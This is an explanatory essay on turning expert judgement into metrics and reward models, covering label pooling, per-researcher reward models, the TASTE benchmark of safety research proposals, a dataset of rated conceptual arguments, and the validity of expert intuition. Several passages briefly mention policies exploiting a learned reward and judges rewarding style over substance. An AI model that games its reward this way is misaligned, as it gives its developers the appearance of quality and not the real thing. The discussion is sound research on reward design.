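Five ratings are only a rough guide to what the profession thinks. If 60% of emergency physicians would send a patient to hospital and 40% would not, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of producing a majority against sending the patient. A model scored against that panel's majority label could lose points for agreeing with most of the profession.

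### Pooling the labels

Developers usually handle disagreement by putting everyone's verdicts into one dataset. If 60% of lawyers prefer summary A to summary B, the Bradley–Terry model puts A's score ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above B's. This small gap reflects the split. But most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the split from verdicts on similar pairs.

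*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model trained this way predicted people's preferences poorly when a question had several acceptable answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The model's predictions correlated 0.57 with these estimates for such questions, compared with 0.80 for questions with a single correct answer.

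Their remedy was to estimate disagreement by having a language model vote on each training pair ten times. If k of n votes go to the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for an 8–2 vote and 0 for a tie. The loss becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), so the reward model has to put more distance between two answers when the votes agree. The correlation on questions with several acceptable answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, while on the others it stayed at 0.80. The test was small, and ten votes from one language model may not divide in the same places as ten people.

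Even with perfect estimates of the split, the trained policy would do little to satisfy the minority. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so when the outputs for a prompt differ mainly in one contested quality, a narrow preference can change the policy almost as much as a strong one. If 55% of lawyers prefer short summaries, the policy may learn to write only short summaries, which 45% of its users will like less.

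Pooling experts' rankings can also create contradictions that no single expert holds. Suppose one lawyer ranks three summaries A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each lawyer's ranking is consistent, but two of the three lawyers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three summaries the same score, and anyone who saw only the pooled data might conclude that the lawyers were careless.

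### Keeping only the agreed cases

Developers can instead discard contested cases. This makes the test cleaner and the training set less noisy, but the discarded cases are often the ones where taste matters, and sometimes there are many. In AcuityBench, 133 of the 362 messages that patients had posted on Reddit (37%) were ambiguous. A metric trained and tested only on the other 63% might show high agreement but would be untested on the ambiguous messages. If it is then used as a reward, it will still have to score contested outputs, because nothing stops the policy from producing them.

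With few raters, the filter also lets contested cases through. If a profession is evenly split over a pair, two experts will still agree half the time, so a rule that keeps only pairs on which both agree will retain half of these pairs and label them essentially at random. Requiring five experts to be unanimous lets through only about 6%, but takes two and a half times as much expert time. Experts can also talk before a verdict becomes final, as raters did for TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals. Discussion can expose slips and missing facts, but a persuasive colleague can also talk others into a verdict they would reject on reflection.

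### TIGER, a reward model for each researcher

The remaining option is to model each expert separately rather than seek a common answer. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas in *TIGER*. They took 400 requests that people had submitted to Hypogenic AI, a service that generates research ideas, and had five language models write 2,000 ideas, five for each request. Two PhD researchers rated how much they liked every idea, from −2 to 2, without knowing which model had written it. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also scored all the ideas as artificial researchers.

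Each of the five raters got a separate reward model, and all five started from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. Training compares the ideas for one request as a list. If their ratings are y_1 to y_5, idea j gets the target share

p_j = e^(y_j / 0.5) / (sum of e^(y_k / 0.5) over all five ideas).

Ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become shares of about 85%, 12%, 2%, 2% and 0.2%. Training adjusts the reward model until the same formula turns its scores into similar shares. With only two ideas, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a graded preference. A second, lightly weighted loss keeps the scores close to the actual ratings, so an idea's score also reflects its absolute quality.

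Gu and colleagues trained the reward models on 320 requests and tested them on the other 80. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as the PhD researcher, excluding pairs the researcher rated equally.

| Reward model learned from | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
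| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The reward model trained on each person's ratings predicted that person best. The one trained on Haiku's ratings did worse than guessing for PhD 2. A developer who substituted a language model's scores for these researchers' ratings would have learned little about their taste. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reward models trained on language models' scores were also given a literature review that the others weren't. Still, the language models' judgements were much closer to each other. In predicting Gemini's scores, the reward model trained on Haiku's scores reached 91.3%, and the one trained on Gemini's own reached 91.9%.

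The evidence for individual taste is weaker. Swapping one PhD researcher's reward model for the other's lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 points for PhD 2, so most of what the reward models learned was common to both people. Eighty requests with five ideas each contain at most 800 pairs, so the smaller gap amounts to 15 pairs or fewer. Gu and colleagues also used these 80 requests to decide which version of each reward model to keep, which favours the model trained on each researcher's own ratings. Neither researcher rated any ideas twice, so it is also unclear whether 80% is close to the highest accuracy possible.

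Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small policy, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO and several safeguards against exploiting the reward. Each PhD researcher compared ideas from their own policy with GPT-4.1's ideas for the same requests, without knowing which model wrote which. PhD 1 preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30.

These results are weak evidence of an improvement. Someone choosing by coin toss would have about a 10% chance of picking the policy's idea at least 19 times in 30, and about a 29% chance of picking it at least 17 times. The true rates could plausibly be from 46% to 78% for PhD 1 and from 39% to 73% for PhD 2. Even the combined result, at least 36 of 60, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If the true preference were 60%, a study would need roughly 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

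GPT-4.1 was also an old baseline. OpenAI released it in April 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared. A harder comparison was possible, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, had written 400 of the ideas in the training set. An 8-billion-parameter policy that matches GPT-4.1 could still be useful, because researchers can run it on their own hardware and keep unpublished ideas private.

A policy could beat GPT-4.1 by writing better ideas in general, without having learned one person's taste. Testing for individual taste would require each PhD researcher to compare ideas from both researchers' policies. Gu and colleagues ran this test only with the three language models as judges. Each preferred the policy trained for it, and the other policies won 3% to 37% of comparisons. The two PhD researchers' reward models were nearly interchangeable, so their policies might be much harder to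 tell apart.

Another result raises doubts about the reward model. GPT-5.6 Terra chose its TIGER policy's idea over one from the untrained Qwen3-8B in 60 of 76 pairs. It chose the policy's idea equally often when the untrained model wrote eight ideas and Terra's reward model picked the best. If the reward model captured Terra's preferences, its pick should have won more often than the untrained model's single idea did. With only 76 pairs, though, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

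### Fifteen comparisons per researcher

Few specialists will rate 2,000 ideas. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers for 15 comparisons each. With so little data, a method has to assume that researchers' tastes have a lot in common and learn only how each person differs. Theirs has three layers:

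- **Shared scores.** A language model scores each research proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone.
- **A population weighting.** A formula weights the six scores to predict which of two proposals people in general would prefer.
- **A personal correction.** The researcher's comparisons adjust the weights and can add conditional rules, which apply only to proposals with certain features.

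The preference for proposal A over proposal B is

U = w·x + Σ α_r·φ_r,

where x is A's six scores minus B's, w holds the weights, φ_r is the difference in how far rule r applies to the two proposals and α_r is that rule's strength. If U is positive, the formula predicts A. Suppose A scores one point higher on novelty and one point lower on generality. With population weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.8 for generality, U is −0.3, so the formula predicts B. If a researcher's comparisons raise her weight for novelty by 0.6, U becomes 0.3 and the prediction changes to A.

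The method is named for how its first two layers are trained. A "teacher" model has access to what happened after each proposal, including results and citations, and uses this to find mistakes in a "student" model's scores and predictions. It then rewrites the student's scoring guide and rules so that they work without that later information. The "population" preferences are the majority votes of three language models with access to the later evidence, rather than of people.

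Each researcher also judged 10 more pairs, which Fan and colleagues kept for testing. A prediction counts as correct only if the method picks the researcher's preferred proposal in both orders, and pairs on which the researcher was more confident carry more weight. The full method scored 0.693. The best of the eight alternatives, a small language model fine-tuned on the comparisons, scored 0.642, and GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt scored 0.479. Part of the lead over GPT-5.5 may come from consistency. Swapping the proposals only reverses the sign of U, so the formula picks the same proposal in either order, while a prompted model can lose points by favouring whichever comes first.

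The table shows how much each layer contributed. Language models simulate the researchers, 50 of whom are based on the publications of well-known quantum researchers and 50 of whom are designed to trade off the six criteria in set ways.

| Version | Seven real researchers | Simulated from publications | Simulated from trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population weighting only | 0.680 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
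| With personal weights | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.593 |

For the real researchers, changing the weights made no difference to the score, and the rules raised it by 0.014. That is about one of the 70 test comparisons, far less than the margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. The rules lowered the score for researchers simulated from trade-offs, whose preferences a change of weights should capture. One would expect this pattern if some real preferences depend on combinations of features, as in the lawyer's case of technical terms and glossaries, but the differences are too small to establish that they do.

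Fan and colleagues' best evidence that reweighting isn't enough is a case study of two researchers who judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. The population formula predicts the same choice for everyone, so it must be wrong about one of them on each of those five. Personal weights predicted both researchers' choices correctly on one of the five, and adding rules raised that to three. One of the three pairs compared an optimal quantum simulation method with a set of circuit-efficient randomised methods. Across all ten pairs, switching from the population formula to the rules raised the number of correct predictions from 4 to 8 for one researcher but lowered it from 7 to 6 for the other. All seven researchers together gained only about one correct prediction, so the other five probably gained nothing.

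A cheaper language model gave more encouraging results. With GPT-5.4-mini, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal feedback to 0.613 after 15 comparisons, although it had been higher, at 0.648, after 13. Feedback may help more when the starting formula is worse. The final score also varied with the starting formula. When Fan and colleagues replaced their population formula with ones derived from three existing judges, the final scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667. A version that started from random weights and an unrefined scoring guide reached 0.670. There were too few test comparisons to distinguish most of these scores.

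In a live test, 20 researchers from several fields browsed proposals ranked by the full method and by GPT-5.5 with the same history in its prompt. In head-to-head pairs, excluding ties, they engaged more with the full method's choice 68% of the time. That suggests the rankings were useful, but the test didn't include the population formula alone, so it's unclear whether the personal correction was responsible.

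### One person's errors

A personal metric learns everything that predicts the expert's verdicts, including her mistakes. Suppose the lawyer believes that a notice period in her country starts when a letter is sent, when it actually starts on receipt. She will prefer summaries that repeat the error. A reward model trained on her verdicts will score those summaries higher, and if the firm tests it on more of her verdicts, the test will count those scores as correct. A policy trained against the reward model will then learn to get the notice period wrong.

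Random slips do less damage when there are many judgements. A reward model trained on 1,600 of one researcher's ratings can average out most of her slips, as a linear model of a clinician does. Fifteen comparisons leave little to average, and if she slips on one comparison in ten, there is a 79% chance that the 15 include at least one slip. Fan and colleagues accept a rule only if it applies to at least five of the comparisons, corrects at least one prediction and spoils none, and improves the overall fit. A rule could pass this test even if the prediction it "corrects" is for a comparison the researcher misjudged.

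Pooling experts' judgements would remove both the errors and the taste that only a few of them share. Removing the errors can matter more, as it did for Goldberg's clinicians, whose averaged ratings matched the diagnoses better than the typical model of one clinician did. Goldberg could make that comparison because the diagnoses were a standard independent of the clinicians' opinions. Without such a standard, a personal model's closer agreement with its expert doesn't show whether her departures from her colleagues are insight or error, because it would agree with her better than a pooled model in either case.

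Individual models can help find those departures. The lawyer's firm could train one metric on her verdicts and another on a colleague's, then pick out the summaries to which the two metrics confidently give opposite scores. Both lawyers would judge these again, with any missing facts supplied, and explain their choices. If they disagree about when a notice period starts, they can look it up and correct the labels. If they disagree about whether a client needs to see the late-payment fee on the first page, neither is mistaken, and the firm has to decide whose clients the summaries are for.

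## Can models match experts' judgement of research?

Two AI safety researchers who disagree about whether an experiment is worth running usually can't look up the answer, because nobody has run it and doing so might take months. If developers want to automate safety research, someone or something still has to choose between proposed experiments, and language models can write proposals much faster than people can read them.

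Some safety research avoids this problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, so a program can score each attempted fix. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains why open-ended research is riskier in alignment than in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until later experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to abandon it. Alignment researchers might not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The paper also lists choosing research directions as one of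 the judgements people are bad at.

### How researchers judged the proposals in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have led to those proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. One question was about an imaginary team whose defences scored well on benchmarks but kept failing against new kinds of attack. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by Opus 4.6, left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

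Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or about ten minutes per proposal.

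Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. The table shows how often the researchers agreed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
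| Any | 53% | 49% |

Researchers who worked alone agreed only slightly more often than chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, but this compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% is based on 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strongly confident preferences after discussion. Agreement with that researcher was 62%, hardly more than the 59% for all of that person's preferences before discussion.

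Discussion may still correct mistakes that averaging would only dilute, since a partner can point out that someone has misread a paragraph. When Baig and colleagues averaged the first scores of strongly confident researchers with those of their discussion partners, agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or doubt about how far proposals had to answer the question. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The most common cause, at 23%, was that they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. Such disagreements can arise even when neither researcher has made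 a mistake and both have the same values, and doing the research could settle them.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest judgements. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 of the 58 preferences. Baig and colleagues could also pair proposals written for different questions, because the researchers had given absolute scores, and this brought the total to 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Of these, 74 compared proposals for different questions.

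Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the opposite discussion pair and checked whether the higher score matched the label. It did 77% of the time, on the 85 pairs where the scores weren't tied. Applying the limit on appearances in other ways gives between 70% and 82%. A more conventional check, using only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

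This filtering makes the labels more reliable by removing the hard cases, which a reward model would still have to score. Agreement was close to chance on most of the discarded judgements, so the data can't show whether either proposal in those pairs was better.

Each label is also a single researcher's preference. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. The researchers in the opposite pair leaned against the label in 16 pairs and towards it in 63, so some labels may go against the majority view in the field. The raters were also fairly early in their careers and sometimes judged work outside their own specialism. Researchers with ten years' experience might have chosen differently or agreed with each other more.

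### How well the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same rubric as the researchers and asked which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original questions. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on general tests, scored 51% and 48%.

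With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be from 50% to 70%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been roughly even. There is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

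Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, compared with an estimated 76% for researchers. The margin of error is wide enough that there may be no gap. Fable 5's score was 61% when the prompt left out the questions. How the task was framed also affected other models' scores. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own preference instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

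The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models judged alone. Before discussion, even strongly confident researchers agreed with each other only 59% of the time, though on a different set of pairs. A researcher judging the benchmark alone might not have beaten Fable 5. In addition, Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it rated lowest, so the rest may differ mainly in ways that similar models can't detect.

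### What the models got wrong

Some models gave quite different answers when the two proposals swapped order. The most sensitive model changed its stated probability that a proposal would win by about 25 percentage points on average. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower.

Models also made errors by judging how well the proposals answered their questions. The rubric told researchers to assume that every proposal answered its question well enough and to judge the research itself. The models were given this instruction too but often didn't follow it. Fable 5 classified the models' explanations and found that when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs that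 shared a question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs per model.

Models may also detect what researchers value but give it too little weight. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models, separately, which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' novelty answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, while their importance answers correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23. But the models' own preferences closely followed importance and had almost no relation to novelty. Dawes found the same weakness in human experts, who chose the right features but combined them badly. Picking the proposal the models judged more novel might have matched the researchers better than the models' own choices did, but this would need testing on new pairs.

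Giving a model more information about the researchers' standards had mixed results. The table shows accuracy when the prompt contained the researchers' rubric, examples of their scores and comments on other proposals, both, or neither.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
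| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |

The rubric raised all five models' scores, by 1 to 15 percentage points. Adding examples to the rubric helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered Opus 5's score by 10 points. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as assuming that a certain researcher marks down projects built on synthetic data. Such a rule is a reasonable way to predict one person's scores, which is what the models were prompted to do, but a poor way to recognise good research, because other researchers may not share the dislike.

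### Rating arguments instead of projects

Choosing between projects involves several questions, including what two people can finish in four months. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025) focuses on the quality of arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues call a question *conceptual* if nobody can realistically check the answer and there is no accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating it. This describes most of philosophy and much of the reasoning about risks from advanced AI.

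The researchers ask experts to rate critiques instead of giving answers, because experts who disagree about an answer can still agree about a critique. For example, a philosopher who accepts utilitarianism and one who rejects it can still agree that a particular objection to it is serious. The dataset, called LMCA, consists of *positions* (texts that argue for something), *critiques* of those positions, and experts' ratings of the critiques.

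One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from two plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this position is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall rating between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1.

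Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
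- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality times strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each sufficient on its own and 50% likely to be true. The conclusion is then 75% likely. Completely refuting one reason lowers that to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that does this has a centrality of 1/3, a strength of 1 and a product of 1/3. The expert starts the overall rating from this product, then adjusts it for insight, clarity and mistakes. Multiplying prevents a brilliant attack on an unimportant claim from earning most of the points, as it could under a weighted rubric.

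### How the experts revised their ratings

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and other experts rated some of the same ones without seeing her scores. When two ratings differed widely, the raters discussed them. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation, and the original stayed on record.

To test this procedure, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, where the rule was to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed. They narrowed most of their large disagreements to within 0.3, and only three remained large. One concerned a critique of the claim that lack of money doesn't make people less free. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters differed on how convincing its central example was. But raters largely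 agreed on the strength of another critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which gives some support to rating arguments instead of answers.

Experts also agreed with each other more than a model agreed with them. On 209 critiques that both experts had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's scores differed from Emery Cooper's first scores by a weighted average of 0.139. The difference for GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.208.

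*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. A model that reproduced the human ratings exactly would score 100. Because those ratings contain noise, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85, which Epoch AI describes as a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts. The best models score well below 85, though Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start approaching it in about a year.

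Opus 5 has the highest score on the researchers' wider index, which also tests logical consistency and decision theory. It scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91, but was close to chance on TASTE. Judging arguments may be a different skill from choosing projects, or TASTE may be too small to measure Opus 5's ability.

Cooper and colleagues list several weaknesses in the dataset. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a model could do well just by recognising the style. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Few positions had both good and bad critiques, which limits tests of ranking. The dataset also depends heavily on one person's ratings, and she checked her biggest disagreements against the best LLM judges. That may have corrected real mistakes, but it could also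 have moved the standard slightly towards the models.

### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a first attempt to turn these ratings into something that could serve as a reward. LLM judges usually write out their reasoning before giving a score. This reasoning varies between runs, so developers have to average several expensive attempts. Training a judge to reason well would also require experts to write example answers, which takes much longer than rating a critique.

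The researchers instead asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open language model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. Before a language model writes its next word or digit, it assigns a probability to every option. If p_k is the probability of digit k, the score is the average digit,

score = sum of k·p_k over the ten digits.

If the model gives a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The judge computes this in one step and gives the same score every time.

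Training only the average to match the expert's rating would allow strange solutions. A judge could match a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers therefore trained the whole set of probabilities towards a bell curve (a Gaussian) around the expert's rating y,

q_k = e^(−(k − y)² / 2σ²) / (sum of the same expression over all ten digits),

where σ sets the width of the curve. With σ = 1 and a rating of 7, the target is about 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, and 5% each for 5 and 9. The loss is −(sum of q_k·log p_k). An answer of 6 therefore costs the judge much less than an answer of 1, which makes sense because the expert might have said 6 on another day.

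The researchers measured the judge's error on pairs of critiques of the same position. The error is zero if the judge orders the pair correctly, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. TASTE counts every wrong answer equally, but it includes only pairs at least two points apart.

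Training reduced the error on held-out critiques in all five splits of the data, and closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8. This training made three passes through the data. On one split, the researchers tried twelve passes, and the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.053, compared with 0.076 after three passes. The longer training used only 262 critiques, while the shorter used 343. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so rating 262 would take roughly 22 to 66 hours. Most specialists' firms could manage that, but the twelve-pass result still needs repeating on the other splits.

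Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially model-written ones. The table covers critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower, all from one held-out set.

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Original model's average score | Original model scored 0.9 or more | Trained judge scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

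The original model was probably responding partly to fluent, confident prose. Cooper and colleagues' dataset may exaggerate the problem, because they deliberately included some weak critiques that LLM judges had overrated. Learning to reject these would be useful early in training, when a policy writes many bad arguments. It would help less once most of the policy's arguments were decent and the judge had to pick out the best. The researchers have not yet trained a policy against the judge, and they expect policies to find ways to exploit it.

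### What the paraphrase test rules out

The trained judge could have learned to reject weak critiques by recognising how language models write. To check, the researchers had it score reworded versions of the held-out critiques. The scores hardly changed, and the judge kept its advantage over the original model. If it had only memorised phrases or a characteristic tone, rewording should have removed much of that advantage.

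They also translated the critiques into Mandarin. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. But after twelve passes on one split, its error on the translations was 0.055, almost the same as in English. This makes English phrasing an even less likely explanation, at least for that split.

But paraphrasing or translating critiques preserves their structure, and probably their relative lengths, as well as their logic. A weak model-written critique might make four general objections, while a strong one written by an expert works through a single example. A judge that rewarded single detailed examples would pass the test without following any of the arguments. The test also doesn't show whether the judge learned what makes an argument good or what Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, tends to like.

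Changing only the argument would be more revealing. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument begin with almost the same words, but the experts' ratings differ by nearly the whole scale because one objects to the wrong premise. An expert could make similar small changes to good critiques, such as blaming a different premise or reversing an example, so that the objection fails. The length, tone and structure would stay the same, so a judge that relied on them would give both versions about the same score.

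## Should the metric follow experts' opinions or results?

TASTE and the dataset of rated arguments both treat experts' preferences as the right answers, so a model that disagrees with the experts loses points even if it is right. That makes sense only if the experts' judgements are valid as well as reliable, but agreement between experts shows only reliability.

Suppose two baseball scouts rate young players mainly by how athletic they look. Their ratings correlate 0.8 with each other, but looks are unrelated to how well the players later hit. A metric could match each scout as closely as the scouts match each other and still be useless for choosing players. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite a real case in which scouts and managers gave too much weight to players' appearance despite ample opportunity to learn better.

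An expert's confidence doesn't show that she is right either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*. The researchers who provided TASTE's labels were also strongly confident, and their confidence may have been as poor a guide to which project was better.

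### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree about experts but found that they mostly agreed. In their view, an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** The situation contains cues that really do predict the outcome, even if the expert can't name them.
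- **A chance to learn it.** The expert has had enough practice, with good and preferably prompt feedback, to pick up those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they judge whether a baby has an infection. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through specific cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

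Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he was predicting. Similarly, if an editor puts her favourite story on the front page and many people read it, the placement may explain the readership.

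In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise in chess masters, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, mathematicians and people who judge livestock, soil or grain. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed like this, so whether to trust an expert depends on the particular judgement.

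When outcomes are recorded, a formula often predicts them better than an expert does. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. The statistical forecasts were more accurate in almost every case, even though the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. A model trained to copy an expert's ratings also tends to predict outcomes more accurately than she does, but a formula fitted to outcomes can correct her mistakes about which factors matter.

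The lawyer, too, probably gets quick feedback on only some of her work. If a summary confuses a client, he will call the same afternoon. If she leaves out a clause that matters only in a dispute, she may not find out for years, or ever. It is therefore safer to base a metric on her judgement of clarity than on her judgement of which clauses to include. Researchers who choose between projects get worse feedback, because they rarely find out how the projects they turned down would have gone.

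### Citations as the standard

A developer could ask which of two pieces of research turned out to matter more, instead of which an expert prefers. For published research, citations are the easiest evidence to collect. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. They paired papers from the same field and period and labelled the one with significantly more citations as better, which gave them 720,341 pairs.

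They then trained language models as judges. The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons in writing and picks one. During training with GRPO, it receives a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the accuracy of a judge based on an open model with 30 billion parameters. A prediction counts as correct only if the judge picks the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

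| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Without this training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test, so the trained judge's lead over it could be due to chance. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in other fields, for instance from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics.

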